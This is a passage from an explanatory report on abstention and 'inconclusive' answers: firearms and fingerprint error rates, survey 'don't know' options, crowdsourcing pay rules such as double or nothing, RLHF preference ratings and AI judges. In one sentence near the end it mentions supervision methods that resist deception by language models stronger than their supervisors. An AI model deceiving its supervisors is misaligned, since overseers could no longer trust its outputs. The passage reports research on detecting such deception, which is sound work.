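This suggests that whether examiners call a pair of bullets from different guns inconclusive depends heavily on the examiner. In Guyll and colleagues' study, too, some examiners often answered "inconclusive" to pairs from different guns and others rarely or never did. When two examiners in the FBI study looked at the same bullets from different guns, they disagreed 45% of the time, even with the three grades combined. So a single examiner's inconclusive is weak evidence that the marks are too poor for anyone to judge.

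In *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners*, the FBI researchers Monson, Smith and Peters (2023) are more positive. They stress that agreement was better than chance and that many disagreements were between a definite verdict and an inconclusive. They consider examiners' decisions trustworthy because examiners rarely attribute items from different guns to the same gun, or items from the same gun to different guns. Dorfman and Valliant reply that beating chance is a very low standard for evidence that can send someone to prison, and suggest that agreement below 90% should raise questions about reliability. Both sides accept the same data, in which direct contradictions are rare but the boundary between a definite verdict and an inconclusive is unstable.

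### Fingerprints: the same errors with four denominators

Fingerprint examiners use a similar three-way scale, and their error rates have caused similar arguments. In 2014 the Miami-Dade Police Department tested examiners and counted 42 wrong identifications. Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann (2018), in *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination*, compare four error rates calculated from these 42 mistakes:

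| Decisions in the denominator | Inconclusives included | Inconclusives left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly those where the true source's prints were absent | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| All decisions | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The police department used the top row. Ausdemore and colleagues object that most of the 42 mistakes happened when the true source's prints were present, so the denominator should include all the decisions made in that situation. In 35 of the 42 cases, the examiner named the right person but the wrong finger. The choice of comparisons mattered more here than the treatment of inconclusives.

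Error rates from different fields are comparable only if inconclusives are counted the same way. According to *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019), the FBI's widely cited false-positive rate of 0.1% for fingerprints leaves inconclusives out of the total. The 0.656% rate for bullets includes them, and would be about 2% if they were left out.

When fingerprint examiners change their minds, they also mostly move to or from "inconclusive". Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the rest became inconclusive.

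### Reporting every verdict

Several researchers publish the rates both with and without inconclusives instead of choosing one rule. Guyll and colleagues found that including inconclusives hardly changed the false-positive rate, which was 0.9% without them and 0.6% with them. But it lowered the share of different-gun pairs that examiners correctly eliminated from 99.1% to 63.5%. The error rates alone don't show that examiners reached no verdict on more than a third of these pairs.

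Swofford and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend publishing the full table of identifications, inconclusives and exclusions for both kinds of pair, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. They also propose separating whether a verdict is correct from whether it is appropriate. In their terms, an inconclusive is neither correct nor incorrect, because it makes no claim about the source, but it is "inappropriate" if the laboratory's written method required a definite verdict. Critics could then challenge unjustified inconclusives without calling them false. This only works if the method specifies how much agreement or disagreement is enough, and the AFTE scale gives no numerical threshold.

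A full table also shows that an inconclusive is evidence. In the Guyll study, examiners gave inconclusives on 35.9% of pairs from different guns but only 6.5% of pairs from the same gun. If same and different guns were equally likely beforehand, an inconclusive would raise the probability of different guns to about 85%. This figure varied with the gun, from 76% for a Beretta to 98% for a HiPoint, which leaves more marks. Guyll and colleagues therefore argue that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence. A jury that took "inconclusive" to mean "no information" would undervalue evidence that favours the defendant.

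Scurich and Albright would replace the inconclusive option with a confidence rating for every judgement. Researchers could then measure how well each examiner distinguishes same-gun pairs from different-gun pairs, separately from how cautious the examiner is. Examiners would have to say which way they lean even when the marks are poor, so researchers could estimate the error rate on those pairs directly instead of relying on bounds of 0.7% and 66%.

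## Opinion surveys: whether "don't know" means the person does not know

Some critics of firearms testing want examiners who can't reach a verdict to say which way they lean. Survey researchers have long tried something similar in experiments, by requiring people who answer "don't know" to guess. They have also offered "don't know" to some people and withheld it from others, to see what the second group says instead.

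### Opinions that look random

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Answers were least stable on whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Converse suggested that a small group had fixed opinions on this question and that everyone else answered at random. If so, everyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, and their second answers should not predict their third. The correlation between those answers was 0.004. Among people who hadn't switched, it was 0.49, close to the predicted 0.47.

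Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. Researchers now call answers from people with no opinion "non-attitudes". Some people in the survey said they had no opinion, so those who answered at random could have said so too.

Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, used the same interviews to argue that far more people had real attitudes, because a person with a real attitude can still give varying answers. The dispute is hard to settle because, if the two sides of a question are equally popular, three rounds of yes/no answers can't distinguish a population of mostly coin-tossers from one in which everyone has a weak opinion. Suppose that 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% toss a coin each time, or that each person leans towards one side and gives that answer about 77% of the time. In both cases, 65%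 of people will give the same answer in two interviews, and just under half will give the same answer in three.

Questions about invented or very obscure laws show more directly that people answer without having an opinion. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the "Public Affairs Act", which the researchers had invented, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about real but very obscure bills, and about three people in ten gave an opinion. When the question explicitly offered "don't know" as an answer, only about one in ten did.

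### Two explanations for "don't know"

More recently, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 US adults online whether they supported or opposed eight policies on ordinary political issues. A random half also had a "don't know" option, and everyone could skip questions. People with the option chose it or skipped the question in 2,868 of 19,240 cases (15%), while people without it skipped only 10 of 19,240. So, at least in online surveys, letting people skip questions does not replace a visible "don't know" option.

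The rate of "don't know" answers was between about 6% and 13% on six of the issues, 20% on cutting capital gains tax and 38.5% on the federal estate tax, which falls on large inheritances. "Don't know" was the most common answer on repealing the estate tax, but a majority supported repeal when the survey did not offer that option. Later in the survey, the researchers repeated some questions without the option. One participant, who had first answered "don't know" about the estate tax, wrote to them that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

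One explanation for these results is that many people have no opinion, and "don't know" lets them say so. On this view, surveys that leave out the option collect many "non-attitudes", which are answers from people with no real opinion. The other explanation is that people often have an opinion but would need to think to report it, and "don't know" lets them avoid the effort. Survey researchers call this "satisficing", which means giving an answer that is just good enough. On this view, surveys that offer the option miss some real opinions.

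The best-known evidence for the second view comes from *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* by Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002). They analysed nine experiments in three household surveys, in which some people had a no-opinion option and others didn't. People with less education and people who put little effort into the survey chose the option more often. People also chose it more when they answered in secret instead of aloud, and on questions late in the survey. A lack of opinions could explain the result for education, but it does not explain the effects of secrecy and question order well.

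Krosnick and colleagues then checked whether offering "don't know" improved the remaining answers. If the option removes answers from people with no real opinion, the rest should be more stable over time and respond more to changes in the question that matter to people with real opinions. Neither measure was worse when the researchers left the option out. Many survey organisations have since stopped offering "don't know" on opinion questions.

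Elkjær and Wlezien tested the two explanations differently. If people who say "don't know" have opinions like everyone else's but can't be bothered to report them, the balance between support and opposition should be the same with and without a "don't know" option. If they have no opinion and guess when forced to answer, removing the option should pull the balance towards 50/50. Averaged over the eight issues, removing it moved the balance only 1 percentage point towards 50/50, which could easily be chance.

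The effect was larger among the 18% of participants who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions about politics. Without a "don't know" option, their support was 5.6 points closer to 50/50 on an infrastructure bill and 7.2 points closer on abortion rights. Among the best-informed participants, the option made almost no difference on these issues. But on three of the eight issues, even the least informed group did not shift in the expected direction, so guessing doesn't fully explain the results.

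The largest shift, on the estate tax, is too big for random guessing to explain. When "don't know" was an option, 39% of the least informed people who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Without that option, the figure was about 49%. To move the figure that far, about nine in ten people in this group would have had to guess at random between the two answers. That seems far too many, given that 38.5% of all participants chose "don't know" on this issue. Part of the shift may be sampling error, or people without an opinion may have leaned towards leaving the law as it was.

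Elkjær and Wlezien also asked people how sure they were of each opinion. Offering "don't know" raised average confidence by 0.2 standard deviations overall and by 0.6 on the estate tax. They take this as evidence that the option removes non-attitudes, but the evidence is only moderate, because people who are reluctant to think about a question may also be unsure of the opinions they do have.

The share of people who answer "don't know" to a survey question is related to how confident the other respondents are in their answers. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (Graham, 2021) compared 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that this share explained about half the variation between questions in the others' confidence. If AI evaluators behave similarly, a high abstention rate on an item is a reason to check the verdicts that other evaluators gave on it. Confident evaluators can still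 be wrong, though, and a question that misleads everyone may produce few abstentions.

### Guesses after "don't know"

Unlike an opinion on the estate tax, an answer to a factual question can be marked right or wrong. If people who say "don't know" to a factual question then have to guess, their guesses show whether they knew more than they admitted.

Suppose a question has *k* possible answers. If a share *w* of the people who said "don't know" actually know the answer and the rest guess at random, their accuracy when forced to answer will be *w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*. Rearranging gives the share who knew:

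*w* = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

If people who said "don't know" are then asked to choose among four answers, an accuracy of 25% means that nobody knew, and each "don't know" marked a person who couldn't answer. An accuracy of 70% would mean that 60% knew and the rest guessed, so a researcher who treated "don't know" as ignorance would be wrong about most of these people. Intermediate results are harder to interpret, because someone who can rule out one wrong answer has partial knowledge and will guess right a third of the time.

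Mondak (2000), in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, objected to treating wrong answers and "don't know" as the same lack of knowledge. Mondak and colleagues argued that some people are more willing to guess than others, which distorts comparisons of their scores. Suppose two people each know the answers to four of ten four-option questions. The first says "don't know" to the remaining six and scores 4, while the second guesses and scores 5.5 on average. Mondak therefore recommended leaving "don't know" out of such tests.

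Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, tested this advice by asking people who had said "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance. Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, reached a similar conclusion with a statistical model of people's answers to many questions, in which "don't know" indicated even less knowledge than a wrong answer.

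In 2011, Robert Luskin and John Bullock used a different method, comparing randomly chosen groups of people whom interviewers had either encouraged to say "don't know" or discouraged from saying it. If discouragement turned 20 "don't knows" in every 100 answers into guesses among four options, chance alone would make 5 of them correct, so only a larger rise in correct answers would be evidence of hidden knowledge. Luskin and Bullock found no such evidence.

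Some people may still hide knowledge. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites several studies suggesting that roughly 3% of people who know a fact answer "don't know". These people can make up a larger share of the "don't know" answers. If 600 people in 1,000 know the answer, 18 of them will say "don't know". If 200 of the other 400 also say it, then 18 of the 218 people who say "don't know", or 8%, know the answer. If all 218 then had to choose among four options, they would be right about 31% of the time, which could easily be mistaken in a small experiment for the 25% expected by chance.

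Brown and Pope (2021) found the exception most relevant to AI evaluation in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*. They repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. On two of them, people again showed no sign of hiding knowledge behind "don't know". People did hide knowledge on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where they do small tasks for pay. Brown and Pope think these workers have learned from attention checks and other quality controls to avoid mistakes. They seem to abstain out of caution rather than satisficing. Many AI annotators work under similar controls, so their abstentions may be less informative than those of ordinary survey participants.

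Forced guesses that are no better than chance show that people abstained on questions they couldn't answer, but not that they abstained on most such questions. Suppose 40 people in 100 say "don't know" to a question with four options and then guess 10 right and 30 wrong, as chance predicts. If 30 of the 60 who answered immediately were also wrong, abstention recall is only 50%, even though all the abstainers were honest.

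### Unstable ratings in AI preference data

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this literature to the human ratings that developers use to train AI systems. They argue that developers should check whether people's responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

One proposal is to check whether a person rates the same item similarly on different occasions, whether the rating stays similar when the wording or the order of presentation changes, and whether the person takes consistent positions on related items. None of these checks can detect a person who consistently misunderstands the question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every check while rating different things.

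The researchers applied the first two checks to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. In 20% of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They then examined 44 cases in which a person had given such different ratings to exactly the same prompt and reply, and sorted them into four kinds of response:

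| Kind of response | Example of one person's ratings | Share of the 44 cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: there is no preference to report | 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite reply to "Hello" | 57% | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
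| Measurement artifact: the person is confused or inattentive | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 9% | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference that isn't yet settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 2% | Use for training |

The 57% is a share of inconsistent cases, so it doesn't mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular. Two different ratings can't show whether a person has no preference or a weak one, just as Converse's interviews couldn't, so Ghafouri and colleagues classed a case as a non-attitude if its content gave no plausible basis for a preference. They report that all the inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, but their definition almost guarantees this result.

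The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but people rated it more than 15 points lower than the other in 7.9% of cases.

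When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half, so removing inconsistent annotators does more than reduce noise. The paper's summary misdescribes this gap as the shift in mean ratings from filtering. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

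The filtered verdicts may not be better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent, because their ratings have little room to differ. Filtering for consistency may therefore select people with extreme views, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that this filtering improves the reward models trained on the data.

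They also consider whether the inconsistent annotators were not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with the wording and content of the prompt. Neither point rules out satisficing, because a person can read carefully enough to pass a check and still settle for a quick rating when a prompt is difficult.

### Would a "cannot judge" option help?

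Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to offer annotators a "cannot judge" option, track how often they use it, and not penalise them for it. Most public preference datasets have no such option. The survey experiments support making it an explicit button, since almost nobody skips a question when the form only allows it. They also suggest tracking its use is worthwhile, because high abstention rates tend to accompany low confidence among those who answer.

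A "cannot judge" option, however, would probably miss many of the responses that worry Ghafouri and colleagues. The person who rated a greeting 10, 50 and 100 had no obvious reason to think the greeting was impossible to judge. The person who gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0 may have been sure both times. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, people felt fairly or extremely sure of 91% of the opinions they gave, and even on the estate tax the figure was 79%. The option only identifies non-attitudes that people recognise in themselves, so developers would still need to repeat some items to find the rest.

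Effort-saving is a more serious problem for annotation than for most surveys. Krosnick and colleagues found that people chose "no opinion" more often when they answered in private and late in the questionnaire. Annotators usually work alone at a screen, often for hours, and choosing "cannot judge" is quicker than comparing two long replies. If they use it to save effort, they will abstain most often on the longest and most complex replies, including some they could have judged reliably. Annotators are also most likely to be truly unable to judge those replies, so the abstention rate alone can't show whether they were saving effort or unable to judge.

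The advice not to penalise abstentions also depends on how developers treat mistakes. Chow's rule implies that an evaluator who is penalised for wrong verdicts but not for abstaining should answer only when completely certain. Brown and Pope's workers seem to have moved towards answering only when certain after years of quality checks. If developers penalise neither mistakes nor abstentions, careful annotators can answer honestly, but tired ones will have no reason to make an effort.

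Developers could measure how much each cause contributes by giving the "cannot judge" option to a random half of annotators, as Elkjær and Wlezien did. If they also shuffled the items, later items would be no harder on average than earlier ones, so a rise in abstentions towards the end of a session would suggest fatigue or effort-saving. They could also ask for a guess after each "cannot judge" on gold items and compare the accuracy of those guesses with chance.

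For preferences without a correct answer, researchers could ask annotators who abstained to choose a reply anyway, and ask again weeks later. If about half chose the same reply both times, most of the abstentions were probably honest. If 90% did, most of these annotators had a preference they hadn't reported. A figure near 65%, like Converse's 13 in 20, would be ambiguous because it could come from a few people with firm preferences or many with weak ones.

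## Crowd workers: paying people to skip questions they are unsure of

Annotators may answer "cannot judge" because they are honest, cautious or trying to save effort, and how they are paid affects all three. Researchers who study crowdsourcing, in which many people do small paid tasks online, have looked for payment rules under which workers earn the most by skipping exactly the questions they are unsure of.

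### Flat pay rewards guessing or skipping

Suppose a worker earns 5 cents for each right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a skip. On a yes/no question, a blind guess earns 2.5 cents on average, so the worker should never skip. A flat rate for every answer, right or wrong, makes guessing even more profitable. But *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) points out that if the organiser pays the same rate for skips, workers can earn the most per hour by skipping everything.

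An organiser can also forbid skipping. GlobalLogic, whose contractors rate answers from Google's Gemini models, used to tell them to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. A contractor with no scientific background could have skipped a niche question about cardiology, according to Techzine. In late 2024, as Android Authority reported, GlobalLogic told contractors not to skip such prompts and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand".

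### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou (2014) proposed a payment rule in *Double or Nothing* that gives workers a financial reason to skip questions they are unsure of. The organiser mixes gold items at random among the ordinary questions and chooses a threshold *T*, the confidence above which workers should answer. Each worker starts with a small bonus, which only the gold items can change. Each right answer on a gold item multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*, and each skip leaves it unchanged. A single wrong answer on one cuts the bonus to the minimum, which is usually zero because crowdsourcing websites don't let organisers fine workers.

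In their example, *T* is ½, there are three gold items and the maximum bonus is 80 cents. The bonus starts at 80 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 10 cents and doubles with each right answer.

| Result on the three gold items | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three right | 80 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 40 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 20 cents |
| Three skipped | 10 cents |
| Any wrong | 0 |

Workers earn more on average by being honest about whether their confidence exceeds *T*. Suppose a worker's other gold items would produce a bonus of *B*. If one more question is gold, skipping it leaves the bonus at *B*, while answering it with confidence *p* gives *B*/*T* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, for an average of *pB*/*T*. Answering is therefore better when *p* is greater than *T*. If *T* is 1/2, a worker with 40 cents at stake who is 60% sure of the last answer expects 48 cents from answering, while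 a worker who is 40% sure expects 32 cents and should skip.

*B* cancels out, so the worker doesn't need to know how they did on the other questions (provided that their confidence in one answer doesn't depend on whether the others are right). They also don't need to know which questions are gold, because answering or skipping a question that isn't gold doesn't affect their pay. Workers who answer earn the most by giving the answer they think is most likely, since that makes *p* as large as possible. This is Chow's rule with *T* equal to 1 − *c*, but the worker now has a financial reason to follow it.

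### Why no other rule will do

Other payment rules also reward honest skipping. An organiser could pay separately for each gold item, giving a full share for a right answer, *T* times that share for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. With the same 80-cent maximum, a worker who guesses at random on yes/no questions and one who skips everything would each earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under double or nothing.

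Shah and Zhou wanted to rule out payments for useless work, so they required that a worker who attempts at least one gold item and gets every attempted one wrong receive the minimum payment. They call this condition "no free lunch". They proved that double or nothing is the only rule that meets it and always rewards honest skipping, even though cancelling the bonus after one mistake sounds much stricter than the condition itself.

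The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly *T*. For such a worker, answering and skipping must pay the same on average, whatever happened on the other gold items:

*T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

If the minimum payment is zero, a worker who gets one gold item wrong and skips the rest must be paid zero under no free lunch. If the worker answers one of the skipped items instead, then by the equation the payments for a right and a wrong answer must average zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this step shows that any set of answers containing a mistake must earn nothing. Since "pay if wrong" is therefore zero, by the equation a right answer pays 1/*T* times as much as a skip, which is the double-or-nothing rule.

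A worker who skips every question still gets a small payment. If skipping everything paid only the minimum, someone who was unsure of every answer would do better to guess. Shah and Zhou proved that no rule can pay only the minimum for skipping everything and still reward workers for skipping honestly.

The rule can be harsh on good workers. One task in Shah and Zhou's experiments had eight gold items. A worker who answers all eight, with a 90% chance of being right on each, would have a 57% chance of losing the whole bonus.

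### Experiments on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested the rule in 2013 on nine Mechanical Turk tasks, which workers completed 945 times in total. Workers identified the Golden Gate Bridge in 21 photographs, dog breeds in 85 images and the regions of 126 flags. Other tasks included transcribing number plates, blurry text and short audio clips. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form and earned a fixed amount per correct gold item, 35 could choose "I'm not sure" and were paid under the double-or-nothing rule, and 35 used a version with two levels of confidence.

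On the bridge task, workers on ordinary pay earned 5 cents for each gold item they got right. Under double or nothing, the bonus started at 5.9 cents and rose by 50% for each right answer, so *T* was two-thirds. In the version with two confidence levels, a wrong answer marked "absolutely sure" cancelled the bonus, and a right one raised it by 50%. A wrong answer marked "moderately sure" halved the bonus, and a right one raised it by 40%.

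Both new schemes produced much lower error rates among the answers given, and in most tasks they cost no more than ordinary pay. In the two-level version, workers were also right more often when they claimed more confidence. Slides on *Double or Nothing* give some figures for equal budgets:

| Task | "I don't know" answers | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 20% | 75% |
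| Dog breeds | 25% | 60% |
| Transcribing text | 25% | 50% |

If these are error rates among the answers given, they allow a rough estimate of abstention recall. For every 100 errors under ordinary pay on the bridge task, workers under the new rule would have made 0.8 × 25 = 20, or 80% fewer. The reduction was 70% for dog breeds and about 63% for transcription. These percentages would equal recall if the new rule had changed only which questions people skipped. But it also gave workers a reason to take more care, so true recall may have been lower.

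Fewer answers could still make the final labels worse. To check, Shah and Zhou took majority votes from random groups of 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases the votes produced fewer errors under double or nothing, often half as many or fewer.

The comparison changed the form and the pay together, so it can't show how much an "I'm not sure" button would have helped with flat pay. A later experiment, in Shah, Zhou and Peres's *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015), used a related form and varied only the pay. Workers could mark every answer they considered possible, and were randomly assigned either a fixed bonus or one that depended on gold items. On all three tasks, the pay rule significantly changed how many options workers marked and how often these included the right one. Payment seems to affect how people express doubt, but the experiment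 doesn't establish how much it improves labels.

Shah and Zhou call their experiments preliminary. They doubt that people who spend a few minutes on a task for a few cents fully understand its payment rule, and wouldn't expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to make much difference. The workers may simply have responded to the warning that one wrong answer would cost them the bonus.

### When an "unsure" option needs fewer workers

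Organisers usually ask several workers each question and take a majority vote. Workers who answer "unsure" are still paid but add no vote, so offering that option saves money only if the remaining votes are more accurate by enough to make up for the missing ones.

Ding and Zhou analysed this trade-off for yes/no questions. When every worker must answer, the number needed for a reliable majority is roughly proportional to 1/(2*μ* − 1)², where *μ* is the workers' average probability of being right and 2*μ* − 1 is the average lead of right votes over wrong ones. If only workers with an accuracy of at least *T* answer, and they make up a share *η* of the crowd, the number needed, including those who abstain, is roughly proportional to 1/((2*T* − 1)²*η*).

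Suppose two crowds are both right 60% of the time on average, so the forced-choice figure is 1/0.2² = 25 for each. In the first, a fifth of the workers are right 90% of the time and the rest do little better than guessing. If only the good workers answer, the figure falls to 1/(0.8² × 0.2), or about 8. In the second, half the workers are right 62% of the time and half 58%. If only the better half answer, the figure rises to about 35, because the organiser loses half the votes and average accuracy rises only from 60% to 62%.

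An "unsure" option therefore helps most when workers differ widely in ability. Ding and Zhou's full formulas also contain constants that favour forced choice, so a small advantage for the "unsure" option in this calculation may not be real. In their simulations with average accuracy of only 52%, the option improved majority votes in all three crowds, and the largest reduction in the number of workers needed came in the crowd with the widest spread of ability.

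All this assumes that the workers who skip a question are the ones more likely to get it wrong. If confident workers were no more accurate than hesitant ones, the option to skip would reduce the number of votes without improving them. Ding and Zhou first analyse an ideal process that filters workers by their true ability, then assume that confidence and ability are positively related. They also suggest admitting only workers who get one or a few gold items right.

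### Weighting workers by what they chose to answer

A majority vote gives every answer equal weight. If the organiser knew that a worker was right with probability *r*, the best weight for their vote on a yes/no question would be ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). This gives a 90% accurate worker about five times as much weight as a 60% accurate one. Organisers rarely know *r*, but they know how many questions each worker chose to answer.

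*Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (2016) develops a weighted vote for tasks that break a classification into several yes/no questions. A worker who skips some of the questions leaves more than one class possible, and each possible class receives the worker's weight. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (Geng, Li and Varshney, 2019) describes a version in which the weight is 1/*μ*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of questions the worker answered and *μ* is now the average accuracy of the answers given. If *μ* is 0.75, the weight is 1.33 for a worker who answers one of three questions, 1.78 for two and 2.37 for all three.

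This weighting favours workers who answer everything, but some of them may be spammers answering at random. Geng and colleagues therefore estimate the number of these spammers and reduce the weight of everyone who skipped nothing. Suppose 7 of 50 workers answer everything at random, 7 skip everything, and the honest workers skip half the questions on average. The formula then reduces the weight for answering all three questions from 2.37 to about 1.62, which is less than the weight for answering two. In their simulations, the corrected weights did better than both the uncorrected weights and an ordinary majority vote without a skip option.

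The weights are based on the assumption that all questions are equally hard, so they don't account for how often each question is skipped. Because people skip difficult questions more often, Shah and Zhou suggest sending frequently skipped questions to an expert or to more workers. They leave open the problem of finding better statistical methods for combining answers from workers who can skip.

Skipping also discards partial knowledge. Shah and colleagues describe two people looking at a photograph of a big cat. One thinks it is a cheetah or a leopard, and the other a cheetah or a jaguar. If both skip, the organiser learns nothing, and if both guess, they may choose the leopard and the jaguar. If they mark every possible answer, the cheetah gets two votes. To discourage workers from marking everything, the researchers cut the bonus by a fixed percentage for each extra option and cancel it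 if the right answer isn't among those marked. As with skipping, the organiser must know the answers to some questions to calculate the pay.

### Workers who fear losses or misjudge themselves

The proof that honesty pays assumes that workers try to maximise their average earnings. Many people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, and under double or nothing every answer puts the existing bonus at risk. Geng and colleagues calculated the effect using prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. With typical values from earlier experiments and *T* set to 50%, a worker would answer only when at least about 74% sure. A worker who is 65% sure would skip, although answering would earn more on average.

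Shah and Zhou reply that a worker may do dozens or hundreds of tasks a day, each worth a few tens of cents, so luck soon evens out. They also show how to adjust the payments if the organiser knows how workers value money. For example, if workers value a payment in proportion to its square root, the four possible bonuses for making no mistakes should be 1.25, 5, 20 and 80 cents instead of 10, 20, 40 and 80. But workers' attitudes to risk vary, so no single schedule can suit everyone, and skips will still partly reflect caution.

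Spammers add to this problem. With two options and a *T* above ½, a spammer who maximises average earnings will skip every question rather than guess. This keeps random answers out of the labels but adds abstentions unrelated to how hard the questions are.

The rule has a more serious weakness when workers are miscalibrated, because it rewards them for acting on their confidence even when it is misplaced. If *T* is 75%, a worker who feels 90% sure will answer, even if such answers are right only 60% of the time. Shah and Zhou tested this in simulations by letting true accuracy vary randomly around confidence, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the benefits of skipping were similar. However, the simulated workers were sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. The simulations didn't test workers who are overconfident on a whole class of questions, and such workers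 produce silent errors under any payment rule. They may become more careful after losing bonuses, but they can't tell from a cancelled bonus alone which answer was wrong.

### When nobody knows the answers

Double or nothing rewards honest skips only because the organiser can check the answers to some questions, the gold items. These must resemble the other questions, including the hard ones. If every gold item is easy and workers realise this, they know that whether they skip or guess on a hard question won't affect their pay.

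This is a problem for preference data, where different replies may suit different people. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold items for this work should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. They propose choosing the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared these items with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Whether annotators passed the realistic items better predicted their accuracy on the remaining comparisons. But this selection leaves out comparisons on which a careful annotator might need to abstain, so the gold items are better suited to rewarding effort than honest abstention.

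Organisers can also check whether annotators are consistent with themselves, which doesn't require known answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose this for preference data and study how to base pay on the results. They compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the score. As the number of checks grows, rising pay approaches the ideal result faster. Going from 25 to 100 checks cuts the company's shortfall from that ideal to about a quarter of its earlier size with rising pay, but only to about two-fifths with the threshold bonus.

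In their model, an annotator either considers a comparison carefully, and so expresses a real preference, or picks at random. The model leaves out annotators who try hard and still can't tell. They might answer the same comparison differently on different occasions and lose pay because they seem lazy.

Ding and Zhou suggest comparing workers with each other instead, paying 1 for an answer that matches the majority, 0 for one that doesn't and *T* for "unsure". This rewards workers for predicting the majority answer, even when it is wrong. Suppose *T* is 0.6 and an AI system's argument contains an error that fools 70% of workers. A worker who spots the error and knows how many workers it fools expects 0.3 for reporting it, 0.6 for answering "unsure" and 0.7 for calling the argument correct, so they would earn most by giving an answer they know is wrong.

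More sophisticated methods, known as peer prediction, score each person's answers by how much they help to predict other people's. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) develops such a method for crowdsourced data. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts the approach to workers who may be copying from a language model, using outside information to score their answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models and reports that it resists deception by models stronger than the ones supervising them.

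These methods can reward honest reports without gold items, but Shah and colleagues note that their guarantees are generally weaker. To reward people for abstaining exactly when their chance of being right is below *T*, an organiser must eventually find out whether their answers were right, even if only later, when a forecast comes true or a program fails. If nobody ever learns the answer, the organiser can't pay directly for honest abstention. One alternative is to pay for it on similar questions with known answers and hope that workers behave the same way on the rest. Another is to pay for agreement and accept that workers may share the same mistake.

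## AI judges: abstaining below a confidence threshold

Organisers have to give crowd workers a reason to skip questions they are unsure of. With an AI judge, the developer can make that decision instead by collecting a confidence score with each verdict and counting verdicts below a threshold as abstentions. Choosing the threshold is hard because the scores are often badly calibrated. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) showed how to choose it using a few hundred items that people had already judged. The method starts with a cheap judge and passes items with low confidence scores to a stronger one. An item counts as an abstention only if no judge's score is high enough.

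### Confidence from simulated annotators

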